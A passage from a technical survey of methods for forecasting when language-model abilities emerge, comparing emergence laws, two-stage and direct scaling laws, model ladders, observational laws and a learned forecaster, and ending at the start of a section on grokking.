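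Part of that spread came from searches that missed the best fit, but a better search doesn't remove all of it. On artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Snell and colleagues used the same kind of search for the emergence law but with far more starting points than usual, so they are less likely to have missed the best fit. The extra starting points don't rule out other curves that fit nearly as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend calculating the full range of predictions from all near-best fits, using an algorithm that guarantees the limits of the range. Their algorithm covers sums of power laws, so it would need adapting to the emergence law.

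### What a tenth of a nat costs

Whether 0.1 nats is a strict tolerance depends on how much compute it takes to lower the loss by that amount. *Llama 2* (2023) plots training losses for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 34-billion-parameter model, and the larger one ends 0.1 nats lower. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so their compute was proportional to their parameters, and the drop took about 2.6 times (34/13) the compute.

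A prediction can be too high or too low, so the range that counts as success is 0.2 nats wide. By the same conversion, one end of that range corresponds to almost 7 times as much compute as the other. The conversion is only rough for OpenLLaMA, because its training text is different and its models are mostly smaller.

The errors on the four main tests were well inside the tolerance. Converted in the same way, they equal factors of about 1.03 in compute on CommonsenseQA, 1.2 on GSM8K, 1.5 on MMLU and 1.85 on CoLA. These errors are a better guide than the tolerance to the method's accuracy when it uses all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. The tolerance matters more for claims about how early a prediction can be made, because it determines which attempts count as successes.

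### How the leads were measured

To test how far ahead the law can predict, Snell and colleagues removed the latest checkpoint from the fit, then the latest two, three and four. With each removal, the remaining models were weaker and the extrapolation was longer. For each test, they took the successful prediction that used the weakest models. Its lead is the compute of the earliest post-emergence checkpoint divided by the compute of the strongest checkpoint in that fit.

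On MMLU, for example, the prediction still succeeded with two checkpoints removed. The strongest remaining checkpoint was trained with about 10^22 FLOPs, and the earliest post-emergence checkpoint with about 5 × 10^22. The lead, which is the ratio of these two figures before rounding, is 4.3. The table gives the error of each prediction in nats.

| Latest checkpoints removed | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
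|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.664 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 2.308 | 0.581 | 1.039 |
| Lead in compute | 3.9 times | 4.3 times | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |

Six of the sixteen attempts with checkpoints removed succeeded. None of the six was on CommonsenseQA, where the lead of 1.9 comes from the full set of checkpoints. The prediction for CommonsenseQA is the most accurate, 0.003 nats from the observed point, but removing one of the nine checkpoints raises the error to almost 1 nat.

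On GSM8K, the method fails with three checkpoints removed but succeeds with four removed. Snell and colleagues count the success and attribute the failure to noise. Noise is a reasonable explanation because the failure is narrow, at 0.110 nats, but the success with four removed is also only one attempt. A forecaster working on a new ability can't see which attempts succeed, and would want to know how many checkpoints can be removed before the method first fails. By that stricter rule, the GSM8K lead would come from the fit with two checkpoints removed. The strongest model in that fit had trained on 629 billion tokens, compared with 210 billion in the fit with four removed, so the lead would shrink from 3.9 to about 1.3.

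Removing three checkpoints happens to remove the three that had already passed the GSM8K elbow. So only the last two GSM8K attempts, one failure and one success, excluded every model that had reached emergence.

The intervals were not a reliable sign of when predictions would fail. On CommonsenseQA with two checkpoints removed, the middle 90% of the sampled emergence points lay between 0.098 and 0.104 nats from the observed one, a very narrow interval that just missed it. With one checkpoint removed, at least 95% of the samples were more than 0.85 nats away.

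The two shorter leads, on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, are also hard to distinguish from a simple guess that emergence will always begin at the loss of the strongest model available. By the Llama 2 conversion, their compute ratios of 1.9 and 2.3 correspond to about 0.07 and 0.09 nats, so this guess would probably count as a success on both tasks. It would fail on GSM8K and MMLU, where ratios of 3.9 and 4.3 correspond to about 0.14 and 0.15 nats. Snell and colleagues do not report a comparison with a guess like this. Their evidence that the law improves on it is strongest on MMLU, where three attempts in a row succeeded.

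The lead times may also be somewhat too long, because they are measured to the first available checkpoint after emergence, and the elbow comes slightly before that. The gap depends on how often the developers saved checkpoints.

### Ranking two sets of pretraining data

The first of two applications was to rank the pretraining data of OpenLLaMA's two versions. The first version used RedPajama, an open imitation of the text Meta used to train its original LLaMA models. According to OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*, the models' accompanying page, the second version used the Falcon collection of web pages, the StarCoder collection of code, and the parts of RedPajama taken from Wikipedia, scientific papers, books and Stack Exchange. The developers kept the other training settings the same.

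On MMLU, the law predicted emergence at a C4 loss of 2.254 nats for the first version and 2.311 for the second. The observed values were 2.226 and 2.318. The predicted order was correct, but the predicted gap of 0.057 nats was smaller than the observed gap of 0.092.

When the real gap between the two versions is below 0.1 nats, the usual standard of success is too loose to rank them, because both predictions could be within 0.1 nats of their targets and still come out in the wrong order. The MCMC intervals are only 0.003 apart, with the first version's ending at 2.261 and the second's beginning at 2.264, and the bootstrap intervals overlap by 0.001.

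It is also a single comparison, and a coin toss would get it right half the time. Snell and colleagues saw the second version emerge first on CommonsenseQA too, but they made predictions only for MMLU. There is only modest other evidence that the second data set is better. OpenLM Research call the second version better, and on their own tests its 7-billion-parameter model averages 0.56, against 0.55 for the first version. Before choosing data this way, a developer would need to see the method correctly rank many pairs of data sets, including some that differ as little as these.

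### A forecast for programming problems

In the second application, Snell and colleagues forecast a result that was not yet known. APPS has 5,000 test problems, and a program must pass every check to count as a solution. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models solved about 2 problems each, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved about 8. Snell and colleagues finetuned all three on fractions of the APPS training problems and predicted that few-shot emergence would occur at a loss of 1.361 nats, about 0.14 below that of the largest model.

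They then used the scaling law for Llama 2's loss to convert this into a model size of about 325 billion parameters, assuming Meta trained the model on the same 2 trillion tokens. Training it would take 4.6 times as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter model, which is slightly further ahead than any prediction they had been able to check.

The 90% range is 244 to 509 billion parameters by MCMC and 225 to 830 billion by the bootstrap. The intervals look similar in nats (1.324 to 1.386 and 1.285 to 1.393) but differ much more in parameters, because the loss falls more and more slowly as models grow. In this region, a tenth of a nat corresponds to a factor of about 3.3 in size, up from 2.6 between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models. Almost any outcome from roughly 100 billion to more than a trillion parameters would therefore meet the 0.1-nat standard.

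Both ranges leave out the uncertainty in converting loss to parameter count. The scaling law used for this has three unknowns, and Snell and colleagues fitted it to four losses read from a chart. If the loss instead kept falling at the rate seen between 34 and 70 billion parameters, it would reach 1.361 nats at about 267 billion parameters. That is inside both ranges, but it shifts the forecast by almost a fifth with the same emergence law.

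The APPS forecast also relied on few finetuned models, using only three, the minimum needed to fit a ReLU. Snell and colleagues tested this minimum on their main tasks as well, choosing three OpenLLaMA checkpoints in three different ways. Eight of the twelve predictions were within 0.1 nats, and the other four missed by between 0.16 and 1.66 nats.

Meta has since released a model whose size falls inside the predicted range, but it doesn't test the forecast. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, 17% of them code, using almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. It also has a different tokenizer, so its loss per token can't be compared directly with Llama 2's. If it solves APPS problems, the cause could be its size, the extra text or the share of code.

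Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further, mostly on code, shows how much the training text matters. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, tested the Code Llama models on APPS with two worked examples in the prompt, as Snell and colleagues had done. The 13-billion-parameter version could make more attempts than the 70-billion one in the same running time, and it beat the larger model by about 5% on the hardest problems. That margin was steady, so the models must have solved some of these problems. Plain Llama 2 solved almost none of APPS, though it had only one attempt at each problem. The additional code in training therefore probably let the ability emerge in a model far smaller than the forecast's 325 billion parameters.

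This doesn't count against the forecast either, since Snell and colleagues made it for Llama 2's own mixture of text, which they suspected was weak on code. A proper test would require training a model of about 325 billion parameters on that mixture, which would take roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOPs, a tenth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3 model. But the text is proprietary, and Meta has little reason to train on it again.

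### Choosing the method on the tests that judge it

Snell and colleagues chose their formula using the same four tests that supply the main results, so the reported errors are probably smaller than a forecaster should expect on a new test. The second version of OpenLLaMA provides a partial check because its models were trained on different text. The formula's error there was only 0.007 nats, but this check reuses MMLU, one of the four tests.

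*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that the formula, the choice of training runs and the fitting method can each change the result. Its leading example is how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the model should grow faster than the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow about equally. Later work traced much of the disagreement to details such as the learning-rate schedule and which parameters to count. Only 19 of the 51 papers came with analysis code, so outsiders often can't check how much a result depends on such details.

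The remedy is to settle the whole method before the test data exist. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for a much simpler problem. Howe trained small two-layer networks on artificial languages and predicted when during training each network would acquire induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. The warning sign was an internal component that attends to the previous token and forms before the network acquires induction.

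Howe's first rule assumed a fixed delay of about 975 training steps between the warning and the ability. The prediction interval, set using 15 runs, contained the true time in all 15 other runs. Without changing the rule, Howe then tested it on new runs, and it was right in 10 of 10 with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a new language. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay, so Howe made the predicted delay proportional to the time already elapsed. Howe settled on this new rule before testing it at another learning rate, where it was right in 5 of 5 runs.

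In total, 39 of the 40 intervals were right, against a target of 90%. This is much stronger evidence than Snell and colleagues' six cases, but it covers only one ability in tiny networks, and researchers already knew the warning sign for that ability. Howe regards forecasting across model sizes as a separate problem.

Howe also measured false alarms by training 33 networks that could not acquire the ability, either because their text contained no repetition to learn from or because they had too few layers. In one language, the simple warning sign appeared in all ten networks that could never learn induction, and Howe had to combine it with a second signal to prevent these false alarms.

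Snell and colleagues chose four main tests on which larger models had already succeeded, so none of them involves an ability that never emerges. Their formula gives an emergence point for any task, even one that a series of models will never learn. The only sign that the series will never learn a task is an emergence point at a loss below the lowest the series can reach.

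## Predicting ability from small fractions of the compute

Snell and colleagues' emergence law can predict abilities only up to about four times the compute of the models it is fitted to. Other methods extrapolate further, sometimes to a thousand times the compute, by skipping the finetuning and extending the trend in ordinary test scores across a series of low-compute models. These methods usually need low-compute models that already score above chance, because flat scores don't determine where the curve will rise or how steeply.

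### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

Besides forecasting GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI predicted the model's pass rate on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems, using models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For the pass rate, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* uses a power law in training compute C:

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The mean is over problems, and the constants α and k come from fitting the small models.

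This mean can't include a problem that some model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. (PassUntil takes heavy sampling further.) It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

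The usual score is the average pass rate, not the mean logarithm. If a model always passes one problem and passes another on 1% of attempts, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but its mean logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. Rare successes count for much more on the logarithmic scale, so it can show progress that an ordinary test would miss. But the method only works if every model sometimes succeeds, and the 15 omitted problems were the most likely to involve skills that the small models lacked altogether.

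OpenAI also gives an example of an ability that is hard to predict, Hindsight Neglect. This task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model is given a bet and its outcome, and has to judge whether the bet was a good decision given the odds. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the curve from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

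### Two stages, with loss in between

Loss falls smoothly even while a test score is stuck at chance. The two-stage method uses this by predicting the target's loss first and then converting the loss into a score. The first stage can be a power law such as

L(C) = (C/C₀)^α

with α negative. The second stage is either a straight line,

Score = w₀ + w₁L

or an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid,

Score = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

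L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is. When a is negative, the score approaches b at losses far below L₀ and a + b at losses far above it. The value a + b should be about chance level.

Any small model can contribute to the first stage, since loss has no emergence point. For the second stage, forecasters can use checkpoints from partway through each run, which gives them many more data points than models. But some of those checkpoints must score above chance, because a line fitted only to scores at chance is flat, and many different sigmoids fit those scores equally well.

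Meta used this method for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports scaling-law runs of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, so the largest had about a 4,000th of the compute of the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta first used these runs to predict the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. To convert that loss into a score, it added its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had about a 45th of the target's compute. The forecast for ARC Challenge, the test of difficult school science questions, was slightly too low. The four-thousandfold extrapolation therefore applies to the loss, while the conversion into a score relied on much stronger models that could already answer many of the questions.

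In *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a straight line for the second stage and call the method FLP. They trained twelve models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters and predicted the scores of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on six tests of reading, knowledge, reasoning, common sense and programming. They saved a checkpoint at every thirtieth of a run and discarded any that scored less than 5 points above chance. The predictions were within 5% of the true score for the 7-billion-parameter model and within 10% for the larger one. These errors are relative, so a 5% error on a score of 60 is 3 points.

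The reduction in compute was modest. Chen and colleagues' twelve small models together used 23% as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter model and 12% as much as the 13-billion-parameter one, according to the FLOPs they list. They needed fairly large models because scores on most of the tests rose above chance only beyond 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, a level that just three of their finished models reached. A power law fitted directly from compute to score did worse on the same models, partly because there were too few data points to fit.

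FLP fits a straight line, which has no lower bound, so it predicts scores worse than guessing for weak models. Chen and colleagues accept this because they designed FLP for models much larger than those in the fit. One could estimate the emergence point as the loss where the line crosses chance, but only after some models had passed that point.

Chen and colleagues also extended the method to pretraining text that mixes code with general writing, using a small neural network to convert separate losses on five kinds of text into a score. Most errors were within 10%, but on TriviaQA, the general knowledge test, they were between 20% and 30%. Scores there rose from below 12 to above 28 as models grew from under 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, and they had no models in between to show how the rise sped up. A forecast can fail this way even when the small models score above chance.

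### Model ladders

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses much less compute. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which develops the open OLMo models. The team trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the compute used for the first target and 1.3% of that used for the second.

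For the first stage, they used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, to predict each test's own loss. This is the loss on the text of the correct answer, divided by its length in bytes so that the tokenizer matters less. For the second stage, they fitted a sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints per test. On MMLU, the fitted curve is

Accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

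which starts from 26% at high loss, about the score for guessing among four options, and reaches 63% at a loss of 0.62 bits per byte. To keep the fit stable, they added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy.

| Test | Questions | Error for the 7-billion model (points) | Error for the 13-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
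| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error is 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On the two ARC tests, the first stage predicted too high a loss, so the final forecasts were too low. A forecaster can get some warning of such errors by checking how much the loss on a test fluctuates between neighbouring checkpoints of the largest of the small models. Across ten tests, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the second stage's error for the smaller target.

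Shrinking the ladder makes its predictions less accurate. When the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Bhagia and colleagues found that adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer. They also used the full ladder to predict the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model, with the ladder taking 0.45% of that model's compute. The errors were larger but followed a similar pattern across tests.

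### The same questions in an emergent format

The ladder works partly because the researchers used ranked classification, which takes the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Small models score above chance this way. In the usual multiple-choice format, where the model has to give the letter of the right option, models this small often score no better than chance on MMLU and similar tests.

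Bhagia and colleagues tracked the two target models' multiple-choice accuracy during training. It stayed at chance, rose rapidly, and then grew slowly. For each model, the rapid rise came at about the same time on every test, near training step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model. This timing suggests that the models were learning to answer with letters, rather than acquiring several unrelated bodies of knowledge at once. By the 6ND rule, the rises came at about 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, about six times the compute of the largest ladder model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, using quite different models, estimated that few-shot emergence on MMLU occurs at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs.

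The ladder could not predict that rise, so for this format Bhagia and colleagues used checkpoints from the target models themselves, taken after the rise. These came from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's training and the first quarter of the 13-billion model's, excluding the early steps. Combined with the ladder's loss forecast, they predicted final MMLU accuracy to within 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. Both forecasts are accurate, but they cover only growth after emergence and could not have been used to predict when the models would start answering by letter.

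Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, group tasks by difficulty and extrapolate from a predictable subset, which also avoids fitting a curve to questions that small models can't yet answer.

### Going straight from compute to score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the loss stage is unnecessary. For models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, their law has only two constants, A and α:

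−log Q = A/C^α

On multiple-choice tests, Q is the accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1:

Q = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

The law can also be written Q = exp(−AC^(−α)), the curve Hu and colleagues derived for pass rates, with compute in place of model size. The curve is S-shaped, with a long, nearly flat start. If Q is 10% at some level of compute and 30% at ten times as much, the law gives 53% at a hundred times as much. It also gives 1.2% at a tenth of the original compute and 0.02% at a hundredth, both of which would look like chance on most tests. The formula can therefore describe emergence well enough, but A and α are hard to estimate before any model scores visibly above chance.

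Krajewski and colleagues don't attempt this. They fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their 130 experiments include models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. The largest error in points was 5.6, on GSM8K, one of the four tests on which Du and colleagues saw a threshold.

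In a comparison with two-stage fits to the same data, the direct law had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.7% for fits with a line in the second stage and 6.4% for fits with a sigmoid. The direct law's averages in this comparison exactly match its averages on five of the twelve tests (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), so the comparison appears to leave out mathematics and programming. All five are multiple-choice tests on which small models improve early.

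Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors, since the second curve may amplify any error in the predicted loss. Bhagia and colleagues give an example from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. They tried a version of the loss that also takes the wrong option into account. On this scale, a model at 0.69 nats is guessing, while one at 0.65 gets 83% of the questions right. A 0.6% error in the predicted loss became a 2.9% error in the predicted accuracy.

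Yet Bhagia and colleagues also tried a single step and found it less robust, with higher errors on four of eight tests. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not change with model size. The two results can be reconciled because the fits had different amounts of data for each unknown. The ladder's single-step formula has seven unknowns, which had to be estimated from only 16 finished models because that fit could not use intermediate checkpoints. Krajewski's law has two unknowns and uses dozens of finished runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters. A direct law is probably better for developers who can complete many runs that score above chance, and two stages for those who can't.

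Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters makes the task harder. Krajewski and colleagues then use

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

for N parameters and D tokens, and the relative error on runs held out from the fit was 6.4%. They also trained a set of models on C4 web pages alone. The two-constant law still fitted eight tests well, but the models scored at chance on code and mathematics, so there was nothing to fit. The law gives no way to tell whether those models would have learned to program with more compute or needed different text.

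### Pooling models that already exist

Training a series of models is expensive, but hundreds of public models already have published scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built scaling laws from about a hundred of these. This is difficult because the same number of FLOPs produces more ability in some model families than in others, for reasons such as better training text.

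Their solution is to place all the models on a common scale of ability. They take each model's scores on several standard tests and use principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. In its simplest form, with one such combination S, the law has two parts:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

Score = h/(1 + e^(−(βS + γ)))

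The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to each model family f and describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. The sigmoid, with its constants h, β and γ, is the same for every family. If a model scores at chance on the task of interest, forecasters can still calculate S from its scores on the other tests and see how close it is to the models that succeed.

With this method, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that performance on several tasks known for emergence follows smooth sigmoids, and that they could predict the scores of stronger models from those of weaker ones. To test the predictions, they fitted the curves to models trained with up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and held out the rest.

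That cutoff limits only compute, so some weaker models had probably already passed the emergence point. Wei and colleagues saw GPT-3's arithmetic begin to improve at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, and Wu and Lo placed the arithmetic threshold for their collection of models at 6 × 10^22, both below the cutoff. For arithmetic, the result therefore supports pooling many families to fill in the early part of the rise, where a single family might have only one or two models. It is weaker evidence that the method would work when every model is still at chance. The shared sigmoid also needs at least a few scores on the slope to fix its position.

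### A limit that moves over time

A score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute may also change from year to year. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured this with about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models from 2022 to 2026. Their models have had post-training, unlike the base models in most of this work. Rather than the average score at each level of compute, they estimate what they call a capability boundary, a curve that 98% of models should fall on or below:

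boundary = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor and H is the height of the rise. At 10^24 FLOPs, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

To test whether the sigmoid curve holds for newer models, Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it on the next, for four periods up to March 2025. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That standard isn't very demanding, since a flat line that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 points over all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

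The estimated boundary moved most in mathematics. In a separate analysis by model size, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% for the earliest models to 94% for the latest on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of this rise may come from training models of the same size on more text, since the analysis fixes the number of parameters but not the compute. Still, an estimate of the size needed for competition mathematics based on the early models would have been far too high for the later ones.

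Zhang, Jin and colleagues checked their forecasts only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they predict what newer training methods can do with those amounts of compute, not with more. They also found that 20% of the budget for testing models is enough to recover the curves, but this isn't a compute fraction in the sense used for the other methods. The boundary can start at chance, but its shape comes from models that score above chance.

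Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto use a common scale of ability. In their data, three combinations of scores account for about 95% of the differences between models, but only the first clearly rises with compute, so extrapolating the other two from compute alone would be risky.

### A trained network in place of a formula

All of these methods choose a curve in advance, and no simple curve suits every test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that linear laws fit closely in only 39% of cases. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a neural network, NeuNeu, on thousands of score curves to predict how a curve will continue.

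NeuNeu has 19.5 million parameters and runs on a laptop. For each forecast, it receives three kinds of input:

- the scores of a model's checkpoints so far on one test
- the amount of compute between those checkpoints, and between the last one and the point to predict
- the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

The third input replaces the average loss, which can be the same for two models that predict different tokens poorly. The output is five quantiles of the future score, with the median as the forecast. The training data came from 144 public pretraining runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks.

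Hu, Pan and colleagues tested NeuNeu by giving it the scores from the first 20% of a new run and having it predict the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted to each task, even though the researchers gave the sigmoid the true future loss. The new runs included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with a different architecture. The middle 80% of NeuNeu's predicted range contained 77.6% of the true scores. NeuNeu picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid.

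Most of the improvement came from the history of scores. A version with no information about loss achieved about 90% of the reduction in error, and adding the average loss did not help. This is discouraging for predicting emergence, because the history of scores is flat before the emergence point. The individual token probabilities contributed only the other 10%, but they continue to change while a score is at chance.

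NeuNeu accepts a flat history as input, so it doesn't strictly need a score above chance. But its average error is weak evidence that it can predict a rise from such a history. Of the 66 tasks, 57 are individual MMLU subjects, so they dominate the average. On those subjects, always guessing the average score from the training data was off by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for NeuNeu. When scores vary so little, a method that missed every sudden rise could still have a low average error. Hu, Pan and colleagues report no separate results for tasks that began at chance and then rose sharply. In this test, NeuNeu is also given the start of the run it predicts, so it doesn't forecast one model from another trained with less compute.

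### How small the models can be

If small models gave reliable forecasts, using very small ones would take the least compute. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues asked whether scaling laws hold for models with only a few million parameters. Several earlier studies had found the laws unreliable below about 100 million. They fitted the law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to check their choices, and tested the result at 268 million.

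They found that the law does hold at this scale, but fitting it accurately took the large search described earlier, with 256 combinations of training settings per scale. Small models need this search because fewer combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Other choices mattered less. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the test forecast by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it, and the method of counting parameters made little difference.

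The compute fraction has to include every run in the search. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a run at 34 million parameters uses a 64th of the compute of a run at the target size of 268 million. But the 256 runs at 34 million together use as much compute as four runs of the target. The method saves compute only if the target is much larger than 268 million parameters, and a second problem arises at that scale.

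Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to different samples of 128 runs at each of the four small scales. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the estimates of the loss floor varied widely. Small errors that barely affect a prediction at ten times the compute can determine it at a million times. They therefore recommend using small models to learn how a design behaves, rather than simply choosing the design with the lowest extrapolated loss.

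Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried this on the old question of where to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range. Developers took nearly three years to settle on placing them before each main block of the network instead of after it. The researchers reached the same conclusion using models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters and the compute of a handful of billion-parameter runs. The accepted design was easier to tune and improved faster as models grew over the range they tested.

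This work predicts loss, not test scores. It connects loss to ability through the rule, mentioned earlier, that models with equal loss have equal ability when their pretraining data is the same. If that rule holds, a developer can prefer the design that reaches every loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities come with which loss. The researchers checked the rule on tests such as ARC Easy, on which even small models score above chance. The data must be the same because pretraining data is the main influence on how a model's training loss relates to its loss on other tasks, as *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found with more than 6,000 checkpoints.

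### Compute, error and starting point compared

The table lists the compute of the largest run in each fit as a share of the target's compute. The whole series of runs used more compute than this. Errors in points are differences in the score itself, and errors in per cent are relative to the score.

| Method | Largest run used, as a share of the target's compute | Error | Tested on tasks still at chance? |
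|---|---|---|---|
| Power law for pass rates, *GPT-4 Technical Report* | at most 1/1,000 | no figure published | no, every model had solved every problem |
| Two stages, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 1/4,000 for loss, 1/45 for score | slightly too low on ARC Challenge | no |
| Two stages with a line, Chen and colleagues | 1/5 and 1/10 | within 5% and 10% | no, only scores at least 5 points above chance |
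| Two stages with a sigmoid, Bhagia and colleagues | 1/80 and 1/200 | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average | no, for the emergent format they used the targets' own later checkpoints |
| Direct law, Krajewski and colleagues | about 1/7 | 2.0 points on average | no, only scores at least 5 points above chance |
| Observational laws, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto | varies, with a cutoff at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs | varies by task | partly, but some models below the cutoff had probably passed emergence |
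| Capability boundaries, Zhang, Jin and colleagues | no extrapolation to more compute | coverage within 2 points on four of six tests | no |
| NeuNeu, Hu, Pan and colleagues | first 1/5 of the same run | 2.0 points on average | no separate results |
| Small-scale laws, Lourie, Cho and colleagues | 1/64 | predicts loss, not scores | no |

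## Predicting when small networks generalise from their share of the examples

Training a large language model hundreds of times to watch one ability emerge under different conditions is too expensive. But a single graphics card can handle hundreds of training runs for small networks on closed tasks, such as filling in a table of sums. Researchers use these tasks to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers unseen ones correctly. During the delay, its score on unseen examples stays near chance, much as a language model's few-shot score does before emergence, and a forecaster has to predict whether and when it will rise.

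### Memorising first, generalising later

Power and colleagues named the phenomenon after seeing it on tables such as division modulo 97. That table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because division by zero is undefined. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the entries and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols themselves indicates that 5 comes after 4.

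The network answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. On the other half of the table, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took about a million to get close to a perfect score.

A delay this long is an extreme case. Power and colleagues had switched off weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, to show how late generalisation can begin. On another table, weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed to generalise within a fixed number of steps. With a large enough share of the table, the delay mostly disappears and the two scores rise together. The network failed to generalise on some other tables. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it never generalised within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

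### How the delay grows as the fraction shrinks

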